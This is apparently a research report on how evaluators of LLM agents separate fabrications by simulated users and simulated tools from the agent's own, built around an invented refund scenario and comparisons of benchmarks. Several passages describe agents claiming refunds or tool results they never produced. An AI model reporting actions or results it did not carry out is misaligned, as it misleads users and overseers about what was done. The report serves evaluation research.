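# Telling tool hallucination from user hallucination when LLM agents are tested in simulated dialogues

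## What is being simulated, and who can make things up?

An LLM agent is a large language model that can call software tools to look up or change records. Companies use such agents in customer service, for example, where the agent talks with a customer, checks an order in a database, applies the company's rules and updates the order. Testing an agent is harder than testing a chatbot on a list of questions, because each step depends on how the customer answers and what the tools return. Evaluators therefore use a second language model to simulate the customer. In some set-ups, another model also simulates the tools, reading the agent's request and writing a reply in place of a real database.

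Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they assert things that nothing in their instructions or inputs supports. In a simulated dialogue, the agent can do this, and so can the models that simulate its users and tools. A simulated customer may quote an order number that the test designer never supplied, or a simulated database may report a rule that the designer never wrote. Either fault can cause a competent agent to fail. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) labels the first user hallucination and the second tool hallucination, and uses another language model, the judge, to look for both in the record of each run. The reliability of these labels depends first on what information each party had when it responded.

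### One test case, one conversation

A test case starts as a file called the scenario. It specifies what the customer wants and knows, what the database contains at the start, and how a correct run should end. The scenario below is invented and is reused in later examples.

| Part of the scenario | Content (invented example) |
|---|---|
| User facts | Name Maya Lind; her email address; order 7731; the blender in it arrived broken; she wants a refund; she does not know the delivery date |
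| System facts | Account balance $450; order 7731 for $80; delivery on 3 May; payment by card ending 2210; refund window of 30 days; today is 20 May |
| Expected outcome | A refund of $80 to the card ending 2210 |

The simulated user, playing Maya, writes that the blender in order 7731 arrived broken and that she would like her money back. Before answering, the agent calls an order-lookup tool with the number 7731, and the tool returns the price, the delivery date and the card. A second call returns the refund rule, and since 20 May is 17 days after delivery, the agent concludes that Maya qualifies. It tells her it can return $80 to the card ending 2210 and asks her to confirm. Once she confirms, the agent calls the refund tool, the tool reports success, and the agent tells Maya that the refund has gone through. The simulated user then emits a marker that ends the conversation.

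In the notation of Chuang and colleagues, a turn runs from a user message to the agent's next message to the user, and a step is one tool call together with its reply. Maya's run has two turns before the closing marker, the first with two steps and the second with one. The full record, or trajectory, is

τ = (U₁, S₁, Y₁, …, U_T, S_T, Y_T),

where U_t is the user's message in turn t, S_t the sequence of tool steps that follow it, and Y_t the agent's message that closes the turn. In their benchmark a run lasts at most ten turns.

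Only the last step in Maya's run, the refund, changed the database. It left the database one entry different from the system facts, which describe its state at the start. A tool reply that reports an $80 refund on order 7731 would be false in the first turn and true at the end of the second, so anyone who checks the tool's replies has to know when in the run each one was given.

### Who sees what

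The usual division of knowledge comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test with a shop and an airline. The simulated user sees a written instruction and the conversation so far, but not the exchanges between the agent and its tools. The agent cannot see the user's instruction. It can query the database only through tools, and the user cannot access the database at all.

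In one of their airline cases, a customer wants to change her latest booking so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent looks up the booking and finds a basic economy fare. The airline's policy does not let the agent change it, but the customer can still cancel because she bought it 21 hours earlier. The simulated user learns about the fare class and the 24-hour rule only from the agent, so it would have had no source for either if it had mentioned them first.

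| Party | Works from | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Company policy, tool descriptions, the user's messages, tool replies | The user's private instructions, the expected outcome, any part of the database it has not queried |
| Simulated user | Its goal, the user facts, the agent's messages | Tool calls, tool replies, the system facts |
| Simulated tool | The system facts, the current state, the agent's request | The user's private instructions |

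The judge, which comes in afterwards, has the scenario and the whole trajectory.

Later benchmarks also keep the simulated user separate from the tools, sometimes for different reasons. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated user no tools so that every tool call in a transcript is certainly the agent's. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) splits the user's knowledge into an opening request and further facts that the simulated user reveals only if the agent asks for them. Under that rule, Maya might begin with the broken blender and give the order number only if the agent asks for it.

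There are exceptions that matter for attribution. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain to the existing shop and airline domains, and in it the simulated user has 30 tools of its own for operating a mock phone. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the user can check, which gives an evaluator a record to compare with the user's answer.

The simulated tool's input also varies. In Chuang and colleagues' design, the tool receives the system facts, the current state and the agent's request, but none of the dialogue. The prompt template that Laskar and colleagues print for their simulated tools also passes in the earlier turns between user and agent. This helps the tool stay consistent, but it also exposes the tool to the simulated user's mistakes.

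### Tools that run as code and tools that a model writes

In the benchmark of Yao and colleagues, every tool is a Python function that reads or writes a database. The shop database has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The same call on the same database always gives the same reply, and if the agent submits a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the function returns an error. The function can have a bug and the database can have a wrong entry, but the tool will not make up an order that is not there. Barres and colleagues had a language model draft the code, mock data and unit tests for their telecom tools, then corrected the code by hand until all the tests passed. The finished code answers the agent's calls without using the model.

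Recent benchmarks still use coded tools. Li and colleagues use them for 507 business tasks and give each attempt its own copy of the backend, so that one run cannot affect the next. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* (2026), the successor to the two earlier benchmarks, scores its new banking tasks by whether the right updates reach a simulated database. Coding the tools removes one source of invention from a test, but the answer key can still contain mistakes. The *𝜏³-Bench* release also repaired airline, retail and telecom tasks in which the expected actions were wrong or ambiguous, many of them after outside audits.

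The main argument for model-written replies is that they save labour. Chuang and colleagues cite AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark of simulated apps, whose developers reported writing about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, another 40,000 for the benchmark and some 1,800 unit tests over 14 months. Chuang and colleagues work at PayPal, where products change faster than that. They replaced the backend with two model-driven subagents, one for account matters and one for shopping, which take requests in ordinary language and return structured data. Another model reads the trajectory after each step and infers the current state, which they call the proxy state because there is no database behind it. A team can set this up quickly and start testing against a tool's description while engineers are still building the tool. Some of the saved effort goes into preparing scenarios instead. Chuang and colleagues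 stress how much care went into their 208 scenario files, since the simulator may have to make up anything a file leaves out.

Their published example run shows how much that can be. A customer asks for his balance and for white running shoes under $150. The balance lookup returns $450.00, a single number that is easy to check. The shoe search returns three products, each with a price, a star rating, a stock count for size 10, three shipping options and current promotions. Each of these values had to come from either the scenario or the model.

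Other teams simulate tools for different reasons. Laskar and colleagues, at the business-phone company Dialpad, wanted to test agents on 281 tools from their production catalogue. They used a language model to imitate the tools because live ones impose rate limits, a stray call could alter real customer data, and many of the services have no separate test environment. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses simulation because its benchmark is so broad, covering 11,004 endpoints (individual functions that outside services offer). Its environment returns a stored reply from the real service where it has one and a model-written reply where it does not. One conversation can therefore contain both kinds of reply, and a judge looking for fabrications would need to know which is which.

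Safety testers leave the most to simulation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents Petri, an open-source toolkit in which a single auditor model invents the user, writes the system prompt and simulates the tools, starting from as little as one paragraph of instructions. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The auditor is supposed to invent details, and there is no list of user facts and system facts to check them against, so whether a given detail is a fabrication often has no clear answer. This makes the two simulator labels much harder to apply.

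It is an open question whether a language model can replace coded tools reliably enough. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests this by evaluating the simulator rather than the agent.

### Three possible fabricators

Suppose Maya's refund fails in one of three ways. The simulated user insists on the wrong order number, 7713, and the agent finds no such order. Or the simulated tool wrongly reports a 14-day refund window, and the agent correctly applies it and refuses the refund. Or the agent tells Maya that her $80 is on its way without calling the refund tool. In all three runs, the card ending 2210 receives no refund, so a check of the final state records the same failure, even though the agent is at fault only in the third.

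An evaluator who blames the agent for the first two runs will understate its ability and may send its developers looking for a fault it does not have. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which describes Sierra's banking tasks, counts invented verification details among the user errors that can stop even a correct agent from succeeding. It is just as bad to blame the simulators for the third run and discard it, because the agent's lies about refunds then don't count against it. To separate such cases, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) derives 16 kinds of failure from a sample of 100 failed conversations in the benchmark of Barres and colleagues. Some are due to the agent, some to the simulated user and some to the test environment.

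The software that passes messages between the parties (the harness) can also produce something that looks like an agent's fabrication. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored 33,583 traces from 13 agents on coded tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0 to 42.5% of traces. Much of this came from one design decision in the harness, which looked first for a line beginning with "Final Answer" and let the model keep writing after a tool call. A model that wrote a call and an answer in one go therefore ended the episode before the call could run. The agent did make up the values in its answer, so it is fair to call this fabrication. But a harness that paused the model after the call would have returned real values, so the rate depends as much on the parser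 as on the models.

### What "tool hallucination" usually means

Most of the literature uses the term for something the agent does. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) apply it to models that make up tools or misuse irrelevant ones. In one of their two tests, the model has no tools and receives a question that needs one, such as the current time in a named village. In the other, it has only a useless tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should admit that it lacks the tool it needs. A model that invents a clock function and reports its output has hallucinated.

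*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) also concerns hallucination by the agent, but covers errors in the form of the call: a tool name that does not exist, an argument that the tool does not accept, or a value of the wrong type. *ToolHACE* (2026) covers what the agent writes after the tools have replied. Its categories include answers that contradict the reply and claims to have done things, such as booking a table, that no available tool can do. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a test of in-car assistants, includes "Hallucination tasks" that remove a tool, a parameter or a result and check whether the agent admits that something is missing.

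This report follows Chuang and colleagues in using "tool hallucination" to mean a fabrication by the simulated tool, such as a tool reply that shortens Maya's refund window to 14 days. If the agent claims a refund it never made or calls a tool that does not exist, we call that an agent hallucination, even where the source uses another name. The two are easy to confuse when their rates appear side by side. Chuang and colleagues report a tool hallucination rate of 1.33% in their default set-up, where the simulator had a scenario to follow. Yin and colleagues report 34.8% for one small open model acting as an agent, with no tools available, in a test designed to induce hallucination. These rates measure different things and can't be meaningfully compared.

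## How are tool hallucination and user hallucination defined?

Chuang and colleagues define the two labels as part of Proxy State-Based Evaluation, a method they first published in February 2026. A run succeeds if it ends in the state that the scenario prescribes, as in the benchmarks with coded tools, but the judge checks the inferred proxy state instead of a database.

### The scenario and the models that read it

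A scenario z has five fields: the user's goal g(z), the user facts u(z), the system facts s₀(z), the expected final state s\*(z) and the expected agent behaviour b\*(z). In Maya Lind's case, the expected final state is the starting database plus an $80 refund on order 7731, and the expected behaviour might be asking her to confirm first. Chuang and colleagues leave out any list of correct tool calls because different sequences can reach the same result.

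Different models read different parts of this file.

| Component | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| User simulator | Goal, user facts, a persona, the agent's earlier messages | The next user message |
| Tool simulator | System facts, proxy state before the call, the agent's request | A structured reply |
| State tracker | The trajectory so far, starting from the system facts | The proxy state after the call |
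| Goal judge | Final proxy state, whole trajectory, scenario | Completed, failed through user error, or failed through agent error |
| Hallucination judge | Whole trajectory, scenario | Two yes-or-no labels |

The persona sets the user's manner. By default it is a "power user", who gives all the constraints up front and wastes no time.

For the k-th tool call in turn t, with q the agent's request, r the reply and s̃ the proxy state, the tool simulator and the tracker work as follows:

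r_{t,k} = f_tool(s₀(z), s̃_{t,k−1}, q_{t,k})

s̃_{t,k} = f_state(τ up to and including step t,k)

The proxy state starts as the system facts, and the tracker changes it only when a call that writes data, such as Maya's refund, gets a reply reporting success. After each call, the tracker reprocesses the whole history instead of editing its previous answer, so an early mistake does not automatically carry forward.

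### The two labels and their rates

The hallucination judge reads the trajectory and the scenario and returns two values, each 0 or 1:

J_hall(τ, z) → {h_tool, h_user}

Chuang and colleagues set h_tool to 1 when the simulated tool produces information "not supported by" the system facts or the agent's request. They set h_user to 1 when the simulated user produces information "inconsistent with" the user facts, the user's goal and the agent's messages. Each rate is an average of these values over a set of scenarios Z:

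Rate(x) = (1/|Z|) Σ_{z∈Z} x(z)

Rate(h_tool) is the tool hallucination rate, and Rate(h_user) is the user hallucination rate. Of the 208 scenarios, 157 are for training and 51 are for testing. Chuang and colleagues run each test scenario ten times and average over the runs, so each rate should be based on 510 conversations.

In the default set-up, a model they call GPT-5o, which they list separately from GPT-5, plays the user and the tools, tracks the state and judges the result, all at medium reasoning effort. The tool hallucination rate is 1.33%, with a standard error of 0.53 percentage points, and the user hallucination rate is 0.67%. That comes to about seven conversations with a tool hallucination and three or four with a user hallucination. (Neither percentage is a whole number of runs out of 510, so a few runs presumably dropped out of the count.)

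These rates are low. What they measure depends on the wording of the two definitions, which differs more than it first appears to.

### "Not supported" and "inconsistent"

A set of facts can support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. A claim that the facts contradict is both unsupported and inconsistent with them, so either wording covers it. If the facts neither support nor contradict the claim, it is unsupported but not inconsistent, so only the "unsupported" wording covers it.

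| The facts… | Simulated tool's claim | h_tool | Simulated user's claim | h_user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| support it | Order 7731 cost $80 | 0 | The blender arrived broken | 0 |
| contradict it | The refund window is 14 days | 1 | The order number is 7713 | 1 |
| are silent | The courier left the parcel with a neighbour | 1 | The blender was a birthday present for her sister | 0 |

In the last row, the tool simulator and the user simulator each make up something compatible with the scenario. Under a literal reading of the definitions, only the tool simulator's invention is a hallucination.

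*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where researchers used it for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a sentence about Chinese trials of a Covid vaccine in a summary of an article that never mentions them. In these terms, Chuang and colleagues' tool hallucination label covers both kinds, while their user hallucination label, read literally, covers only the intrinsic kind.

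They may have meant the broader sense, since they cite the survey for the user label. Their user hallucination rate also rose when they deleted user facts, which is hard to explain if the judge only looked for contradictions with the remaining facts. However, they do not print the judge's prompt, which would contain the working definition.

There is a decent argument for judging the user more leniently. Real customers have lives outside the order, and a simulated one that could say nothing beyond its file would sound stilted. Gholami and colleagues build this leniency into their simulator. Their prompt lets the user introduce its own preferences and constraints, but forbids it to attribute to the assistant or the tools any name, number, date or identifier that has not already appeared in the dialogue. Under this rule, Maya could say that she prefers email to phone calls, but not that the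 agent had already quoted her a 60-day refund window.

An invented detail can change the test even if it is compatible with the user facts. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that introduced a travelling companion with no basis in the scenario. In another run of the same scenario, the agent reported that it could not verify a booking, but the simulated user confirmed made-up reservation details anyway, and the rest of the task proceeded on false information. Either case would be labelled a user hallucination only if the user facts included something that ruled the invention out. A less detailed scenario rules out less, so under a literal reading of the definition, there are fewer user hallucinations for the judge to find.

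The gap extends beyond small talk because Chuang and colleagues do not include the system facts in the list of things a user can contradict. Suppose Maya says she paid $120 for the blender. The price in the database is $80, but her user facts include no price. If the agent has not yet told her the price, her claim contradicts nothing on the list and h_user stays at 0. This is somewhat reasonable, since she cannot see the database and real customers misremember what they paid. But the agent now has to settle a dispute about money that the test designer never wrote. If the simulated tool had returned the same $120, h_tool would be 1.

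The user label also depends on whether the scenario records what the user does not know. Maya's file states that she does not know the delivery date. If the simulated user opens with "it came on 3 May", the date is correct, but the message conflicts with the user facts. Without that line in the file, the same message would pass. Chuang and colleagues' printed example includes a borderline case. The customer says he is "seeing $450 on my end" in his first message, before any tool has returned a balance. He is repeating what he was given if his user facts include the balance; otherwise, he has guessed or invented a number that the account tool then confirms. The user label is 0 either way, because nothing in the conversation conflicts with $450.

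Taken literally, the definitions set an easier test for the simulated user than for the simulated tools, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the two default rates that the user is twice as reliable.

### The current state is missing from the tool label

Chuang and colleagues instruct the tool simulator not to go beyond the system facts, the current proxy state and the agent's request. But when they define tool hallucination, they leave out the current state and name only the system facts and the request.

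Suppose that after her refund, Maya asks the agent to check that it went through. The agent looks up order 7731 again, and the tool returns the order with an $80 refund on it. This is correct, and the tool rightly took it from the proxy state. But the refund is not in the system facts, and the agent only asked to look up an order, so h_tool is 1 under the literal definition. If the tool had returned the order as it stood at the start, the output would have been wrong and h_tool would have been 0.

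The same thing can happen with balances, and it could happen in the sample scenario that Chuang and colleagues print in full. The customer, Sarah Cook, wants white running shoes in size 10 that her balance will cover, and she always adds $200 when it falls short. Her balance is $100 in the system facts and $300 in the expected final state. If the reply to her top-up request gives a balance of $300, the system facts and the request together support it, since $100 plus the requested $200 makes $300. A later lookup that returns $300 would lack that support, because the system facts still have $100 and the lookup request contains no amount.

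Part of that scenario depends on timing in the same way. The expected agent behaviour is to show Sarah no shoes, on the grounds that every running shoe in the catalogue costs more than her $100 balance. That reason no longer holds after the top-up, when she has $300 and the only white running shoe is within her budget at $139.

The judge probably didn't apply the definition this strictly. It can infer the updated record from the trajectory, which shows whether a refund or top-up succeeded, and flagging every correctly updated record would probably have produced a rate well above 1.33%. The omission looks like a wording mistake. However, the hallucination judge still has to reconstruct the state at each step, because Chuang and colleagues list no proxy state among its inputs, although they give the final proxy state to the goal judge.

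A later PayPal paper, with Chuang and Kulkarni among its authors, defines the current state in a way that would close the gap. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGen, a system that generates practice conversations for training agents. In StateGen, a fact belongs to the current state only if it was in the system facts at the start or has since been created by a tool call with authority to write. If the tool label used that state instead of s₀, Maya's second lookup would be supported and the stale reply would be a hallucination.

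The other source of support, the agent's request, raises a smaller problem. The definition has to include it because a request to change something brings in new values, such as the $200 that Sarah wants to add, which is not in the system facts. But Chuang and colleagues join the two sources with "or", so a claim supported only by the request would count as supported. If the agent asks the tool to confirm that Maya is within the 60-day window, and the tool replies that she is, the request supports the reply even though the system facts contradict it. A sensible judge would flag this reply anyway. To cover it, the definition would need a second clause that counts any contradiction of the current state as a tool hallucination, whatever the agent asked for.

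### One label for the whole conversation

Each conversation gets one value of h_tool and one of h_user, however long it is. In one version of Maya's run, the simulated tool adds a courier's name to the delivery record, nobody mentions it again, and she gets her refund. In another, the tool shortens the refund window to 14 days and also reports that the card has expired, and the agent refuses the refund. Both runs have h_tool = 1 and h_user = 0. The labels do not record that the second run had two fabrications, or that these led the agent to refuse the refund.

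The judge's labels also don't show where in the dialogue a hallucination occurred. A reply that misstates the refund window does damage if it comes before the agent decides, but very little if it comes after the refund has been issued. When both labels are 1, they don't show which simulator went wrong first, and an evaluator would want to know that before blaming either.

A per-conversation rate also depends on how long the conversations are. If each of K tool replies had the same independent chance p of containing a fabrication, the chance that a run earns the label would be

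P(h_tool = 1) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 0.5%, a run like Maya's, with three tool replies, would get the label 1.5% of the time, and a run with ten replies would get it 4.9% of the time, even though the simulator is equally reliable on each reply. Real errors are not independent, since an invented courier may well reappear in later replies, but longer runs would still get the label more often. About a quarter of the conversations in Chuang and colleagues' test set have five turns or more, so their 1.33% is an average over short and long runs and would change if the proportions did. Benchmarks with different typical lengths can't be compared on this rate without some correction.

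Failures can also be labelled more finely. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits each turn of its simulated user into two steps, updating its plan and writing its message. A language model then marks every step against a set of yes-or-no checks, and only steps that pass every check become training examples. This requires many more calls to a judge, but it shows where in the conversation each failure occurred. Each tool reply could be checked in the same way.

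### How other schemes divide the ground

Few other schemes have separate labels for the simulated user and the simulated tools. Most score only one party, and similar names can make it unclear which one.

StateGen is the easiest to misread, because it comes from the same company and uses almost the same term. Its judge gives each conversation eight scores, each out of ten. One is for "tool-call hallucination", which measures whether the *agent* invented tool calls, parameters or results. Khedar and colleagues report a mean of 9.66 over 49,331 conversations and cite it as evidence that their state manager, the counterpart of the state tracker, stops simulated tools from inventing records. The score can't support that claim. If the simulated tool wrongly returned a 14-day refund window for Maya and the agent reported it faithfully, the agent would have invented nothing and should score well.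 The judge would also have trouble detecting the tool's mistake, since it receives the transcript and the expected final state but not the system facts. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) likewise uses "tool-use hallucination" only for the agent's errors, but extends it to misplaced arguments and inputs that do not fit the task.

For tool hallucination, *EnvSimBench* compares the simulated environment's output with the result of real code executing the same call. The code returns a definite result for every field, so a simulated value either matches it or is wrong. This removes the difficulty of judging unstated facts, along with the distinction between "unsupported" and "inconsistent" values. However, the method requires working code, which Chuang and colleagues set out to avoid writing.

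*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) adds scoring of the simulated user alone to the customer-service benchmarks of Yao and colleagues and their successors. A language model writes four to eight criteria for each task from the user's private instructions, and each criterion must quote the passage it rests on. One family of criteria, groundedness, covers contradictions, unsupported personal details, invented information that the user was meant not to know, and claims to have done something that the user never did. In one run, the simulated customer says it is turning off airplane mode but doesn't make the tool call, so the phone stays in airplane mode. Groundedness is the broader test that Chuang and colleagues apply to tools but, on a literal reading, not to users. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, also has a judge for the user only. The judge's prompt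 makes the user's hidden instructions the ground truth and does not hold the user responsible for tool errors.

Jain and Sandhu also count faults that involve no fabrication. One simulated customer opens a telecom call by giving its name and phone number before the agent asks for them. Both details come from the customer's instructions, so neither of Chuang and colleagues' labels applies. But the instructions also tell the customer to wait until the agent asks, and by speaking early it does part of the agent's work. The user hallucination label therefore doesn't measure whether the simulated user played its role properly, and a benchmark could report a user hallucination rate of zero even if its users gave all their details in the first message.

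## When is a statement unsupported by the scenario facts?

To assign either label, a judge has to decide whether the speaker had any basis for a particular claim, such as a tool's reply that order 7731 arrived on 3 May. The judge can do this by comparing the claim with the facts the speaker could use at that moment. The answer is clear unless those facts neither support the claim nor rule it out, and evaluators have different rules for that case.

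### A test for a single claim

A message usually contains several claims, and the judge should check each one separately. Maya Lind's opening message contains three: order 7731 is hers, the blender arrived broken, and she wants a refund. For each claim, the judge collects K, the set of facts that the speaker may use at that moment.

For the simulated tool, K is the current state plus any new values in the agent's request, such as a top-up amount. For the simulated user, K is the user facts, the goal, the persona and everything the agent has told it so far. If the simulated user has its own tools, as in the telecom tests of Barres and colleagues, K also includes their results.

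A claim c that K supports may be stated or derived, which makes four possible relations:

| Relation | Condition | Example from a tool's reply about order 7731 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | K contains c | The order cost $80 |
| Derived | K does not contain c, but c must be true if K is | The order still qualifies for a refund on 20 May |
| Contradicted | c cannot be true if K is | The refund window is 14 days |
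| Silent | K leaves c open | The courier's name was Tom |

The scenario facts K support a claim c if K ⊨ c, meaning that c is true whenever everything in K is true. They contradict c if K ⊨ ¬c. If neither holds, c is undetermined. Any sensible rule counts a contradicted claim as a fabrication, so evaluators disagree mainly about undetermined claims.

A probable claim is easy to mistake for one that follows from the scenario. The scenario facts imply that Maya still qualifies on 20 May. But suppose the tool also returns the last day for a refund. That day is 2 June if the count starts the day after delivery, and 1 June if it starts on the delivery day. The scenario does not specify which day to count from, so neither date follows from it, though either would look fine in a reply.

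Language models are good at producing what is probably true, which makes this mistake likely. In one case from *EnvSimBench*, an agent submits three wildlife observations by three different observers, about 11.6 days apart. The tool's real code accepts all three. All six models that simulated the tool got the reply wrong, some by rejecting the call for breaking a rule that isn't in the code. Nothing in the tool's definition implied such a rule, though a wildlife database might well have one.

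The judge also needs all of K. Gholami and colleagues split each conversation into three requests and show their judge only the tool replies for the request it is scoring. In one conversation, a tool reported that a customer's cryptocurrency wallet held 2.50 ETH and 3,000 USDC. At the next request, a different tool returned an empty list, and the agent repeated the earlier figures. The judge labeled the figures fabricated. The answer may have been wrong, since the two tools disagreed, but the figures came from a tool reply that the judge wasn't shown. A judge that sees only part of K could make the same mistake about a simulator's statements.

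### Closed world and open world

The closed-world reading treats the list of facts as complete. Most databases work this way. If there is no row for order 7713, the order doesn't exist, and a tool should report that it found nothing instead of inventing a result. The reading has to be weaker for a simulated user. Maya's file gives no postcode, but she presumably has one, so the missing fact is unknown rather than false. She should say that she can't provide it instead of making one up.

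The open-world reading treats the list as incomplete, so a speaker may fill a gap with something plausible that doesn't contradict K.

Suppose Maya's agent mistypes the order number and looks up 7713. A closed-world tool returns an error, and the agent can check the number and try again. An open-world tool may return an order the test designer never wrote, perhaps for a $35 toaster. The agent may then refund it, and the run can no longer end in the expected state. A second agent making the same mistake might get a different invented order, so the two agents would not be taking the same test. These are good reasons to choose the closed-world reading when the final state decides the score.

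Other evaluators have good reasons to choose the open-world one. *Gecko* (2026) simulates tools so that an agent can try out its calls and improve them. If the agent tries to read something that is absent from the supplied state, the simulator must make up realistic values in the correct format instead of returning an error. An error would suggest that the agent's call was faulty when the supplied state was merely incomplete. The simulator may not invent constraints, and it may not contradict the supplied state or any earlier successful reply. If one lookup makes up a courier called Tom, the next must also return Tom.

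*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trains language models to simulate terminals, search engines, phones and other environments, then uses a judge to compare each simulated response with the real one. The terminal judge's instructions state that the simulator has only the information shown in the session. The simulator must exactly reproduce the contents of any file the agent wrote earlier in the session, but the contents of a file that existed before the session need only be plausible and in the right format. Requiring an exact match for those earlier files would penalise the simulator for lacking information it was never given.

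The same team is less lenient about tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. The judge penalises content absent from the real reply, although live figures may vary within reason and generated IDs need only look valid. For web search, the judge checks additional content against real-world facts and penalises it only if the real reply clearly contradicts it. A separate check covers operations that should fail, such as deleting a file that does not exist. A simulator that reports success fails this check, even if its output looks plausible.

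An evaluator's choice depends largely on what they are testing. *Qwen-AgentWorld* tests the simulator, and it would be unfair to expect its output to match hidden facts. Chuang and colleagues test the agent, whose task can change because of an invented fact.

### The rules evaluators give their simulators

Barres and colleagues instruct their simulated user to treat anything missing from its scenario as "unknown or unavailable". Their task format has separate fields for what the customer knows and does not know. In one retail task, Ivan Hernandez knows his name, user ID and postcode but does not remember his email address. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify him by email or by name and postcode. If the simulated user made up an email address, the agent's lookup would fail, and the agent would have to recover from a problem the designer had not intended.

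When a scenario lacks something the user needs to continue, Barres and colleagues tell the user to end the conversation with a special out-of-scope marker. This helps with attribution because the marker shows that the scenario has a gap, which a made-up answer would hide.

Gholami and colleagues combine the two readings. Their simulated user may add details of its own but may not invent what the assistant or the tools have said. When the agent asks for information, the user may even supply an ID it wants to use. This distinction is hard to maintain. In one of their published conversations, the user asks about an upcoming Los Angeles Lakers basketball game, and the agent cannot find the schedule. The user then says it has checked the team's website and that the first home game is on 28 October against the Sacramento Kings. Neither the date nor the opponent appears earlier in the dialogue.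 The rule did not forbid this because the user presented the game as its own discovery, and the program that checks user messages did not flag it.

Khedar and colleagues have the clearest rule for simulated tools, which is that a fact missing from the system facts can enter the current state only through an authorised write. Looking up an order is not a write, so if the lookup reply includes a courier called Tom who is not in the system facts, Tom does not enter the state, and a later reply that mentions him is unsupported too. This prevents an invention from becoming a fact through repetition. *Gecko* has the opposite rule, that the first mention of Tom binds every later reply, which at least keeps the agent from seeing two different couriers for the same order.

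The prompt that enforces Khedar and colleagues' rule is less clear about facts the state omits. It requires the simulator to find a transaction if the state shows that it exists and to return an error if the state shows that it does not. But databases rarely list transactions that do not exist, so the instruction works only if the model already treats an unlisted transaction as nonexistent, which is the closed-world reading.

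A closed-world tool also needs a complete scenario. If a customer wants to dispute a charge that is missing from the system facts, the tool has to report that the charge does not exist, and the agent cannot succeed. Khedar and colleagues therefore validate their scenarios. A program checks that the user facts and system facts refer to the same records and that every dispute has at least one transaction. Language models then answer six questions about each scenario, including whether the goal is achievable and whether the amounts and IDs agree. The researchers use only scenarios without serious findings.

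*AppWorld-UL* (2026) uses a different standard for simulated users. Its reviewers asked whether a human with the same knowledge would have responded similarly, and judged only 4 of 312 replies (1.3%) incorrect. This standard sensibly allows small talk. But a human asked for a postcode would normally give one, so a reviewer might accept an invented postcode as natural. This means the error rate doesn't measure how often simulated users make unsupported claims.

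| Source | Speaker | What the speaker may do when the facts are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | User | Treat the fact as unknown, or end the conversation |
| Gholami and colleagues | User | Add details of its own, but no system or tool facts |
| Chuang and colleagues | Tool | Add nothing beyond the state and the agent's request |
| Khedar and colleagues | Tool | Add nothing, except through an authorised write |
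| *Gecko* | Tool | Fill in realistic values for reads |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, terminal | Tool | Fill in plausible values for whatever the session has not shown |

### Eight statements from Maya's case

The table applies the test to eight statements that could occur in Maya's conversation. The open-world column uses *Gecko*'s rule for the rows about tools and Gholami and colleagues' rule for the rows about Maya.

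| Statement | Relation to K | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, after the agent offers her $80: "Yes, $80 is right" | Stated | Supported | Supported |
| Tool, after a successful $100 top-up: the balance is $550 | Derived | Supported | Supported |
| Tool: order 7731 arrived on 13 May | Contradicted | Fabrication | Fabrication |
| Maya, in her first message: "It came on 3 May" | Contradicted | Fabrication | Fabrication |
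| Tool: the blender has a rating of 4.6 stars | Silent | Fabrication | Allowed |
| Tool: there is no order 7713 | Silent | Supported | Not allowed: the tool should supply an order |
| Maya, when the agent asks for her postcode: an invented postcode | Silent | Fabrication | Allowed |
| Maya: "I'm in a bit of a hurry" | Silent | Fabrication, if taken strictly | Allowed |

Maya started with $450, so the $550 balance is correct if her $100 top-up succeeded. Chuang and colleagues use a similar example to explain how to keep a scenario consistent: adding $100 should raise the balance by $100 if the system facts include a valid source of funds. Maya's file lists the card that paid for the blender but does not say whether she can top up her account from it. A strict judge could therefore object to the tool's earlier report that the top-up succeeded. The designer could prevent this by adding one line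 to the system facts saying that she can use the card for top-ups.

The judge must check where a claim came from as well as whether it is correct. Maya's message includes a delivery date she is not supposed to know, but a judge that compares the message only with the system facts will pass it. If the agent had mentioned the date first, she could have repeated it.

The invented postcode and the remark about being in a hurry have the same relation to K, but they should get different labels. An agent may use a postcode to verify the customer, and a wrong one could end the task, whereas nobody will check whether Maya is in a hurry. A judge could reasonably count a silent claim by the user as a fabrication only if another party might check it or act on it. This rule would catch the invented Lakers game while leaving the user free to chat. Chuang and colleagues' definition of user hallucination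 lacks this condition, so the judge's prompt would have to add it.

The same condition would be risky for tools. A star rating has no effect on Maya's refund, but it could easily determine which product an agent recommends to a shopper. A tool's reply also looks authoritative, and the agent usually has no other source to check it against. The closed-world reading is therefore the better default for everything a tool returns in a test that scores the agent.

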